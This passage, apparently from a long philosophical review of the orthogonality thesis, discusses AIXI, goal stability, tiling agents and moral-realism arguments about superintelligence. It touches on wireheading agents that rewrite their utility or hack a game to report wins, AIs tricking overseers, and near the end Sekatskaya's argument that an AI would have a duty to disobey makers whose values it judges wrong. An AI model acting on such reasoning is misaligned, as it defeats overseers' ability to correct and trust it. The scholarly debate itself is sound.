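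Σ 2^−K(ν) × (expected u from following π in environment ν)

where the sum runs over every environment ν. The goal comes in only through u. The rest of the formula is about which worlds are likely and what would happen in them.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the possibilities down to two environments that predicted its observations equally well. The second takes three more bits to describe, so the first has eight times its weight, and their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The agent can pull one of two levers. In the first environment, the left lever makes three paperclips appear in front of its camera and the right lever makes one. In the second, the left lever makes none and the right lever makes 20. The expected number of paperclips is 24/9, or about 2.7, for the left lever and 28/9, or about 3.1, for the right, so an agent that wants to see paperclips pulls the right one. An agent that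 wants to see as few as possible would understand the levers equally well, do the same sums, and pull the left one.

Wyeth and Hutter's definition also covers Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking" agents. These agents consider the same possible worlds as the original AIXI and plan in the same way, but they seek surprises instead of reward. If both kinds count as possible advanced agents, strong inevitability is false.

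There are some limits on the choice of u. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a payoff of 1 − 1/t, where t is the turn on which it presses. Pressing on turn 2 yields 0.5 and pressing on turn 100 yields 0.99. Waiting one more turn is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. They exclude such cases by requiring u to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough stretch of history determines u's value to any desired precision. This rules out some goals about what happens eventually, but hardly any of the goals that people argue about.

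### What AIXI cannot do

A more serious limitation is that nobody could ever run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is by definition the upper bound on one measure of intelligence, but that no computer could calculate the measure or AIXI's choices. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) traces the problem to the sum over every possible program and to the use of K, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. No general method exists for finding that program.

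Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI might not always be as intelligent as its admirers say. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and more generally there are many ways to assign the starting weights. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices of weights are so bad that AIXI never learns to act optimally. It can stick to a mediocre policy forever, as long as that policy brings in a tolerable amount of reward. However, this problem doesn't favour one goal over another.

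Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per turn, and he argued that it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. A 1,000-bit program is 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence, but 2^1,000 is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. AIXItl is mathematically possible, but at any useful size it couldn't exist in our universe.

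Both versions have another limitation, which Yudkowsky pointed out when Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* in 2012. The draft said that AIXI would work with any utility function, and Yudkowsky replied that this was false. AIXI maximizes a signal that arrives through its senses. One can give it a different function of its sense data, as Wyeth and Hutter later did, but it is much harder to give it a goal about things in the world, such as making diamonds. Its hypotheses can describe the world in any terms, so there is no fixed place in them to look for a diamond. An AIXI meant to pursue diamonds would instead try to make its camera show diamonds, and a good picture would work as well as real ones. In the version published in 2013, Armstrong wrote more carefully that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal.

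Christiano worries that a powerful agent might be unable to hold human values. According to Arbital's report of his view, one possible reason is that only goals about sense data are simple enough for an AI to supervise as it retrains itself. AIXI doesn't answer this worry, because its goal is about sense data and is therefore the kind that would survive retraining.

AIXI refutes one version of strong inevitability, the claim that pure reasoning leads every possible mind to the same goal. Nothing in the formula would make the agent that wants paperclips in front of its camera give up that goal, however much it learned. Arbital adds that there is "no known reason" to expect efficient, realistic versions of such agents to exist for happiness but not for paperclips. That is true, but it doesn't prove that the paperclip versions can exist, and weak orthogonality needs a realistic agent for every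 goal if "possible" means possible in our universe. AIXI has no bearing on convergence, which is about AI that humans could design.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

AIXI also can't rewrite itself, because it computes its choices outside the world it acts on, and nothing that happens in that world can change it. Arbital acknowledges that if AIXI were the only example, reflection might still undermine orthogonality, since agents that can examine and change themselves might all end up with one particular goal and easily outperform the rest.

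The usual reply, which Bostrom gave in 2003, is that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he refuses.

One might object that the same reasoning would make any belief permanent. Someone who thinks the sky is green will not want to become someone who thinks it is blue, because they think that person would be wrong. Arbital answers that a sensible agent wants its beliefs to depend on evidence, because accurate beliefs help it get what it wants. If it thinks the sky is probably green, it will want to look up and change its mind if necessary. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on a sensor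 reading.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the story as a theorem and found that it holds for only some agents. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

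Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it multiplies the value of each further step by 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Suppose also that honest chess would earn it an average of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have by then, so it rewrites itself to get 10 instead of 5. A "realistic" agent judges every future by the function it has now. After a rewrite it would have no reason to play well and might earn, say, 0.1 per step by its current function, for a total of 1 instead of 5, so it leaves its goal alone.

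The paper also describes an "ignorant" agent, which judges by its present goal but doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved only for the realistic agent that every optimal policy keeps pursuing the original goal. They assumed that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, so it keeps its goal even though it could change it. The theorem supports orthogonality because it holds for any utility function of the kind they consider. It does not rule out the AI hacking the chess program to report a win, since that would leave the AI's utility function unchanged.

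The hedonistic agents complicate any general argument against convergence because, whatever goal they start with, they have an incentive to swap it for one that any outcome satisfies. In the worst case, according to the paper, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its reward, much as grim inevitability predicts. In milder cases, it wouldn't mind if someone switched it off. A builder who used this design could not count on any goal to last, but one who knew about the problem could choose the realistic design instead.

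Many learning systems don't meet the theorem's conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three: the agent must use a model of the world to evaluate futures by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how changing itself will affect its behaviour, and its goal must not favour the change. Agents that learn without a model of the world fail the first condition, the common method Q-learning fails the second, and agents that learn their goals as they go may fail the third.

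The theorem also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops this assumption and finds that an agent that sometimes chooses badly can drift away from its original goal exponentially fast, because each bad change it makes to itself can make the next one worse. Inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't cause this. Real agents make mistakes, so the result weakens the idea that they will keep their goals. But it gives no reason to think they would all end up with the same goals, as inevitabilism requires.

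### Tiling agents

Gandhi has to decide about only one pill, but an AI that improves itself would have to approve a series of successors, each perhaps cleverer than the last. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this with "tiling" agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes these as agents that will approve the construction of highly similar agents, including agents with similar goals. The name compares the succession of agents to a repeating pattern of floor tiles.

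The obvious way to build such an agent runs into a problem in logic. Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. Before it builds a successor that works the same way, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system of logic, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the last, until none is left.

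Researchers found ways around this. According to Arbital, the latest work as of early 2017 described agents that could reason about themselves, approve of their own goals and cope with uncertainty about logic, but their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time grows like 2^(2^n), a statement of size 5 takes about four billion steps, and one of size 10 takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The maker can choose any utility function for each of these designs.

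Arbital uses this to challenge inevitabilists, who think that all AIs will come to value sapient life. They must claim that people can make these hopelessly slow designs efficient if the goal is to protect sapient life, but not if it is to make paperclips. That would indeed be surprising. Arbital also says that this work gives "no hint" that orthogonality is false. This point is less persuasive because the researchers left the goal unspecified, so any difficulty that depended on the goal would probably appear only when someone tried to specify one and run the result.

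Later work suggests the problem was further from solved than Arbital's summary implies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still lists tiling as an open problem, along with the harder task of building a trustworthy successor that is more intelligent than its maker. One difficulty is that an agent that can't write down exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor wants it too. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and offers two new logics that avoid this.

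Another approach considers agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents, but he didn't show that they tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) provide some theorems showing that agents tile if they use updateless decision theory. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance.

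In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, and the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent then gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no earlier self is really trusting a later one. They want the agent to approve of a future self whose exact choices it can't predict, which is the position of anyone who builds something cleverer than themselves.

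An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but its choices can undermine its own goal. In one of Demski and colleagues' examples, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too and get only $5. Such an agent might want to change how it makes decisions, even though its goal stays the same. Demski and colleagues prove that it has no reason to modify itself if several conditions hold, including that there are no traps like this one and that each modification changes only one of its responses. It must also know how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. They compare this to knowing how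 good your next chess move will be before you have thought of it.

They call their results "mathematical sketches" and hope further work will produce a version that is more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic". The proofs never specify what the agent wants, so they apply equally to an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants human welfare.

Yudkowsky told Geraschenko in 2016 that tiling agents "seem to directly show stability of arbitrary goals". This is roughly right for idealised agents, and it refutes the idea that the ability to reflect must, by itself, lead every possible mind to the same goal. It does not refute incompleteness, which is about what humans could build, or rule out the possibility that some goals are stable only in agents too slow to exist. It is also compatible with diagonality, if diagonality is only a claim about how real, imperfect minds tend to develop.

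### Armstrong's determined builders

*General purpose intelligence* tries to extend the argument from ideal agents to real ones. Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI whose job is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish some goal G. If the designer would succeed, the AI it designed is possible, even though the designer could not exist. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that a clever agent could have G must also believe that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and a very good reason to try.

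The argument's weak point is that the designer would build whatever was best at making paperclips, which might be an AI that wanted something else and made paperclips for payment. Armstrong can say that this AI still has paperclips as a goal, because he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By this definition, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. The definition makes his conclusion easier to reach, but it blurs the line between final and instrumental goals, and strong inevitability is a claim about final goals.

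He then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can give it a huge variety of goals. Human motives already range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and he thinks people could copy any of them in an AI. They could go further by turning instrumental goals into final ones. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests putting the gunman and the victim into one program, in which a simple part checks progress towards G and threatens a clever part that wants to survive. If the clever part is anything like a human, he expects it to adopt G as its own in time, making the threat unnecessary.

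His main argument against convergence comes next. In the 2013 version he says how small the "small set" of goals has to be: smaller than the range of motives that humans have now. For convergence to be true, he argues, all of the following must hold for the vast majority of goals G:

1. A superintelligence with goal G could exist.
2. Someone or something that has goal G could build a superintelligence.
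3. Every attempt it makes to build one with goal G fails, and the result has some other goal instead.
4. This happens even if the builder knows about the danger and tries to avoid it.
5. An agent with goal G that makes itself more intelligent can't keep G either.

Armstrong defends the first two with his earlier arguments, so anyone who believes in convergence has to accept the other three or reject those arguments. The builder has a strong reason to prevent the change, since it will get less of what it wants if its creation wants something else. A builder with immoral goals, for example, would try to make an AI that didn't care about morality. Armstrong finds it very unlikely that such builders would always fail.

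Armstrong says that the argument also works against incompleteness, "but in a weaker fashion". For convergence to be true, something must thwart nearly every builder, whatever their aims, and lead all their AIs to the same few goals. Incompleteness requires only that some goals be impossible to give an AI, and the reason could differ for each goal. One might be too hard to explain to a machine, and another might always break down when the machine improved itself. Armstrong's draft defined incompleteness as the claim that "some goals" are impossible. In 2013 he changed this to "large categories" of goals, which is harder to establish, but he still thought incompleteness more plausible than convergence.

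Many people worried about AI doubt that builders can control what they build, but Armstrong's argument against convergence does not depend on such control. Suppose that one builder aims for paperclips, another for knowledge and a third for human welfare, and that all three fail and get AIs that want staples, applause and prime numbers. If failures scatter this widely, convergence is false. Armstrong makes this point himself when he asks why people who expect builders to miss their targets assume convergence rather than divergence. His argument does require that builders do not all fail in the same way. They might if they all used the hedonistic design that Everitt and colleagues describe. Armstrong's answer would be that builders who knew about the danger would use a different design, which assumes that one is available.

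Refuting the incompleteness thesis does require showing that people can control an AI's goals. Even if accidents in design produced AIs with widely varying goals, none of those AIs might want human welfare. The only way to show that people could build one that did is to show that they could give it that goal deliberately. Armstrong offers several methods. People could build an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle about the results of each possible action and choose the action that best served G. Alternatively, a committee of human-level AIs could watch over a superintelligence and check everything it did.

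Both methods assume some of the control that is in question. The oracle has to answer truthfully, which it might not do if it had goals of its own, and the human-level AI can ask only about plans it can think of. Armstrong concedes that the committee would fail against an AI clever enough to trick or seduce any group of human-level minds. He also says that his arguments don't prove orthogonality for agents that people could build. He defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals of those agents.

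Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, questioned the argument against convergence in the comments on the 2012 draft. He suggested that an agent may be unable to improve itself beyond some point without "philosophical ability", meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state precisely. The same ability may also reliably lead any agent that has it to decide that some particular goal is the right one. If so, Armstrong's builders would have to choose between an AI that kept their goal but stopped improving and one that kept improving but changed its goal. Wei Dai's evidence was that humans, who can rethink the theory they use to make decisions, also tend to choose their goals by philosophical reasoning, while simple artificial agents do neither.

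Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough about philosophy to rule this out or to call it likely, and that he had set out to show only that convergence was very unlikely. Wei Dai thought that even "very unlikely" was too strong. Another commenter asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve the goal it already had. Wei Dai accepted that an agent with a definite goal might have no reason to give it up, but doubted that humans have definite goals. He suggested that if evolution nearly always produces minds like ours, philosophy might be the only way for such minds to get them.

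## Arguments that knowing what is right would compel any mind

Wei Dai left open why philosophical ability would lead different minds to the same goal. One explanation, the hopeful form of strong inevitability, is that some goals really are better than others, and that a clever enough mind would discover which ones and adopt them. On this view, an AI that started out wanting paperclips would give up that goal, much as an astronomer gives up a theory that doesn't match the planets' motions.

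### Three premises

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, named three things that would have to be true for this to work:

1. Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality, which doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.
2. Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
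3. Moral internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act on it.

Philosophers usually use "cognitivism" for the more modest view that moral statements express beliefs, which can be true or false. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He remarks that the universe would be beautifully benign if its laws guaranteed that anything clever enough would strive for the good.

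The argument needs all three premises. Suppose an AI's only goal is to win at the board game Go, and it notices that it would win more easily if it killed everyone. If there are no moral truths, the AI can learn that people disapprove of killing, but there is no moral fact for it to discover. If there are moral truths but intelligence doesn't reveal them, the AI may remain ignorant of them however intelligent it becomes. And if it learns that killing is wrong but the third premise is false, it can respond, as Häggström imagines, with "Yes, but so what", and keep pursuing its original goal.

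Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on the second premise. Evolution presumably gave people the moral feelings that helped their ancestors survive and raise children, and would have done so whether or not those feelings matched any moral truth. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this makes the alignment problem harder to pose as well as to solve. An AI that learned morality from human writing would inherit people's moral mistakes. It might be clever enough to correct them, but only if there is evidence of moral truth besides what people feel and think.

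Even with all three premises, strong inevitability does not follow unless morality settles everything that an agent should want. Häggström suggests that the true morality might be, for example, to obey the Ten Commandments or to maximize the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. One AI that obeyed the Ten Commandments could still devote itself to paperclips and another to beetles, because the Commandments forbid neither. An AI that had to maximize pleasure minus suffering would have far less choice. Häggström notes that even a true morality might leave some decisions to arbitrary tiebreakers, so AIs that followed it perfectly could still end up with different goals.

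### Sincere judgements and compelled minds

Philosophers usually mean something weaker by "internalism" than Häggström's third premise. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), by the philosopher Leonard Dung, is mainly about this difference. Ordinary internalism is a claim about moral judgements. In its strong version, it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motive, or at least some reason, to do it.

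The standard objection is the amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong and gives others good advice, but feels no inclination to avoid being cruel. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong. On their view, he may use "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or he may lack the concept.

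Similarly, an apology isn't sincere unless the person making it feels some regret, but it doesn't follow that everyone who learns they have hurt somebody will feel regret, because a person can know exactly when an apology is due and feel none.

Arbital calls the view that what is right must motivate every mind that understands it "universalist moral internalism". If that view is true, there can be no such professor, and no superintelligent version of him. Ordinary internalism allows both but describes them differently. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. He points out that strong internalism allows this too, and implies that the AI was not making a sincere moral judgement, which he says "is not comforting".

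A defender of the hopeful argument could answer that a superintelligence would know every truth anyone can know, and that nobody can know that killing is wrong without sincerely judging that it is. But this makes the second premise harder to support. A superintelligence would surely acquire the kind of moral knowledge the professor has, but it might not care. If moral knowledge includes caring, skill at prediction and planning may never produce it, since the professor's failure to care isn't due to stupidity. The argument works only if there is a single kind of knowledge that intelligence is bound to produce and that is bound to motivate.

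Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers on how many specialists accept the premises. About 65 per cent of metaethicists (those who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45 per cent preferred externalism, which denies this necessary link between judgement and motive. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both realism and internalism could be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent. It would be 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make it lower.

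Many internalists also accept only a conditional version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, warns more generally that theories philosophers developed for human ethics may need substantial revision before they apply to an AI. Lu would credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles, intend to follow them, and revise them when they proved inconsistent. Because these are separate requirements, Lu's account allows for an AI that can work out what is right but does not intend to do it.

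### Hume, Korsgaard and the shmagent

David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that a bus leaves at six gets people to the stop only if they want to catch it. If moral beliefs work the same way, universalist internalism is false, because the belief that killing is wrong will restrain only those who already want to avoid doing wrong, or who want something else that killing would prevent.

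Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate by themselves can support orthogonality, but as Bostrom has pointed out, orthogonality does not depend on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom added that an agent might choose means to its ends flawlessly but lack some other faculty that it would need to comprehend the moral facts fully. An inevitabilist therefore has to refute Hume and also show that the moral motive always outweighs other desires and that any agent skilled at planning would have this other faculty.

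Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of what is moral and a stronger motive to do it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard is perhaps the best-known modern defender of this tradition. In her view, acting, as opposed to merely moving, requires making oneself into a unified agent who follows principles, and anyone who does so is already committed to certain norms. Philosophers call this theory constitutivism because it derives norms from what constitutes being an agent. If these norms included moral ones, no AI could act without being committed to them.

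Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that an agent can be unified and still be horrible. His example is a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering and directs everything he does to that end.

David Enoch made a different objection in 2006. He imagined a "shmagent", a being that resembles an agent in most ways but lacks whatever constitutivists think every agent must have. If Korsgaard told it that its movements didn't count as actions, the shmagent could agree and carry on. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch argues that even if being an agent involves certain norms, those norms may be as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. They would matter if there were some independent reason to be an agent. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but don't give anyone a reason to play.

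According to the philosopher Leffler, the standard reply is that the shmagent's demand for a reason to be an agent is self-defeating, because anyone who makes it is already deliberating about reasons, as agents do. Leffler still thinks the objection is a significant problem for constitutivism. The reply is even less help against a paperclip maximizer, which might go on making paperclips without ever asking for a reason.

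The constitutivist argument depends heavily on what "agent" means. AIXI is an agent in the thin sense that it chooses actions to bring about outcomes, and nothing in its formula commits it to caring about anyone else. In a more demanding sense, an agent governs itself by principles that others could share. Being an agent in this sense may involve more commitments, but a superintelligence might not be one. Some critics accuse constitutivists of using the thin sense to show that nobody can avoid being an agent and the demanding sense to show what agents are committed to.

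### Petersen's superethical paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky's early case for building a superintelligence was close to the hopeful argument, though he later changed his mind. Others still defend something similar. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, holds that the ability to recognise objective value is part of the definition of intelligence. By that definition, a system with great computing power and an arbitrary goal would be a "superhuman narrow optimization" and not a superintelligence. People who worry about such a system can accept the new name and still have the same reasons to worry.

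The philosopher Steve Petersen makes a more careful argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), though he describes himself as playing devil's advocate. He tries to use only principles that Bostrom already accepts, with one addition. He begins with how hard it is to state a goal. An AI built to maximize paperclips would need to know whether staples count, whether clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether a clip counts if it will never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into clips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

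This leads to a problem that Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If an AI changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must appeal to some standard, which seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the AI can judge its goal by coherence, a standard too formal to be a goal itself. The AI tries to make its beliefs and possible goals fit together with as little conflict as it can. A goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres would fail this test.

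Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. His example is the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who shares the indifference of Parfit's man to future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. To Petersen, she seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

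For software that can be copied, split and rewritten, there may be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. An AI that wants its successors to continue its plans will see both as part of the same thread. Petersen adds that the thread also extends back to the AI's designers, so what they wanted is relevant to what the AI's goal really is, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the AI will see that she too belongs to threads that include other people. In the end the AI tries to reconcile the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

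The backward step seems the least secure. A paperclip maximizer has reason to care about its successors' goals, since successors that want paperclips will make more of them, but it has no similar reason to care what its makers wanted. Petersen can answer that his AI doesn't yet know what its goal is, and that its makers' intentions are an obvious place to look. This would be a good answer if the AI were trying to find out what they meant, but an AI that tries only to be coherent might settle on a different, equally coherent goal, as Gibbard's Caligula did.

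Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, because each step of his argument is plausible but all of them have to be right. Six independent steps, each with an 82 per cent chance of being true, would give about the same figure. His argument also does not cover goals simple enough to specify in advance. If someone could define a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, and that goal were enough to produce a superintelligence, his argument does not rule out that "we would still be in serious trouble". In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), he still says it is unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

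### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, instead criticize the standard argument that AI might cause human extinction. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true when read charitably. But the first seems to be about general intelligence, which covers nearly everything humans can do with their minds, and the second about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the premises do use different senses of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

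They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. Humans can also reconsider their own goals. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the goal.

Müller and Cannon consider whether the argument for extinction could work if both premises were about instrumental intelligence. Their test case is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. According to people who fear AI, they write, this machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that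 killing everyone is bad. They find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can think far enough beyond the game to plan a bank robbery could not also question its goal.

Häggström replies that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine could mean either that the machine can consider it or that the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, including the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence should stop it from believing that. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing all humans would make the machine lose some games of Go, then the statement is false, and a clever machine will reject it for the same reason.

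Like Bostrom, Häggström thinks that a paperclip maximizer would judge any other goal by its present one, and so would nearly always keep the goal it had. He describes an exception, in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximizer and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip within reach unless it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips as big as Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximizer agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips than refusing would.

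This reply assumes that "better" and "utility" must be relative to the goal the AI already has, which a moral realist denies. Häggström admits this. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent AI couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now accepts that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumed that such stable final goals are possible. The disagreement with Müller and Cannon is therefore still about the three premises.

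Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also far weaker than strong inevitability. They argue only that people who fear extinction need a reason to think that a general intelligence would not reflect on its goals and revise them. They don't claim that more intelligent beings are automatically more ethical. Even if all superintelligences did revise their goals, they would not necessarily arrive at the same ones; two generals on opposite sides, for example, can both be good at deciding which battles matter.

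Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at moral reasoning, but he writes that it could correctly answer every question about what one ought to do and still not want to do it. He thinks undermining orthogonality requires showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Current training methods give him some reason to doubt that it does, because people can train a system to pursue more or less any reward. For example, some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. But he considers it an open question whether training on an arbitrary reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

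The obvious counterexample is that humans seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that people are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any. Dung suggests that humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up on reflection. Both could be right, but an AI might be no less confused than people are.

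### The realist essays

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the hopeful argument with more conviction. It argues that Parfit's man would stop being indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays if he were fully rational, because he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. It argues that an AI vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

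Bostrom's answer to Parfit's example was that the man could be irrational and still intelligent. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that intelligence and rationality are so separate in practice. An AI that took over the world would presumably know calculus and know that there are no married bachelors. If it could work out these truths, which are not facts about the physical world, it might work out moral truths too. Evolution shaped people to reproduce by giving them a general ability to reason, and they have used that ability to question their instincts.

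But a paperclip maximizer has less reason to correct moral mistakes than mathematical ones. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5, or making a mistake in calculus, would leave it with fewer paperclips, while a mistake about whether paperclips are worth making would not. It might still discover the moral truth as a by-product of being good at reasoning, but it would need a motive to act on it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a fully rational agent would have that motive. If so, the argument is about full rationality, which Bostrom's thesis is not about.

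The essay is more persuasive about what is likely. We can imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which he thinks is a hoax, but we don't expect a superintelligence to be like that. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer is therefore poor evidence that one will ever exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, finds it odd that an AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never use it to question its own instructions. He acknowledges that this is possible but denies that it's "trivial."

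Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism a probability of 85 per cent and the orthogonality thesis about 50, then tries to raise the first figure by arguing that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. Bentham's Bulldog gives this wager even odds, which halves the remaining 15 per cent, and concludes that there is "still a 92.5% chance that moral realism is true". This is a mistake, because the wager could at most give people a reason to act as if realism were true and can't make it more probable. A commenter also objected to the premise, since someone who thinks morality is a product of human minds can still want humanity to survive. Häggström, who is very sceptical about realism, says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

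Another commenter compared moral axioms to Euclid's postulates. The parallel postulate seemed too obvious to question until mathematicians found that dropping it gave other, equally coherent geometries. An AI that didn't begin by assuming that happiness and sentient life are good might develop a morality that is just as coherent but that people would find appalling. A realist can reply that only one of these moralities is true, but must then explain how the AI would find out which.

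A later essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, reaches the more cautious conclusion that superintelligences are "likely to be moral" if there are moral truths. It argues that intelligent agents would then tend to have true moral beliefs, as they tend to have true beliefs in general, and that these beliefs influence what they want. The essay disputes Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals, but concedes that its argument does not work against weak orthogonality.

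Readers questioned the word "likely". One pointed out that each step describes only a tendency, which could be weak, and that an AI just clever enough to disempower humanity might still be far from the moral truth. Intelligence could also improve an agent's beliefs on average without improving its moral beliefs. An engineer can learn from a bridge's collapse that something was wrong with the design, but it is hard to say how an AI would learn that its ethics were wrong.

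In *Against Coercion* (November 2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya suggests moral realism as one way AIs might come to share human values voluntarily. She thinks that trying to control an advanced AI by threatening to modify or delete it will teach it to pretend. But if moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans and AIs could discover them independently and agree. She calls this "a decent chance, and not certainty", because nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how to discover them.

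Sekatskaya also holds that a free agent can recognise an obligation and still break it, which in effect rejects Häggström's third premise. Surprisingly, she then says that if there are objective moral truths, an AI will depart from human values only where those values are mistaken. But an AI that is free to do wrong could depart from them anywhere. Her view would also disappoint anyone who wants an obedient machine, because an AI that found its makers' values were wrong would have a duty to disobey them. She expects it to reject any values that treat it as a mere tool. Since people can't rely on moral truth to solve the problem, she proposes a social contract under which AIs would have legal rights.

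### Weaker positions that remain

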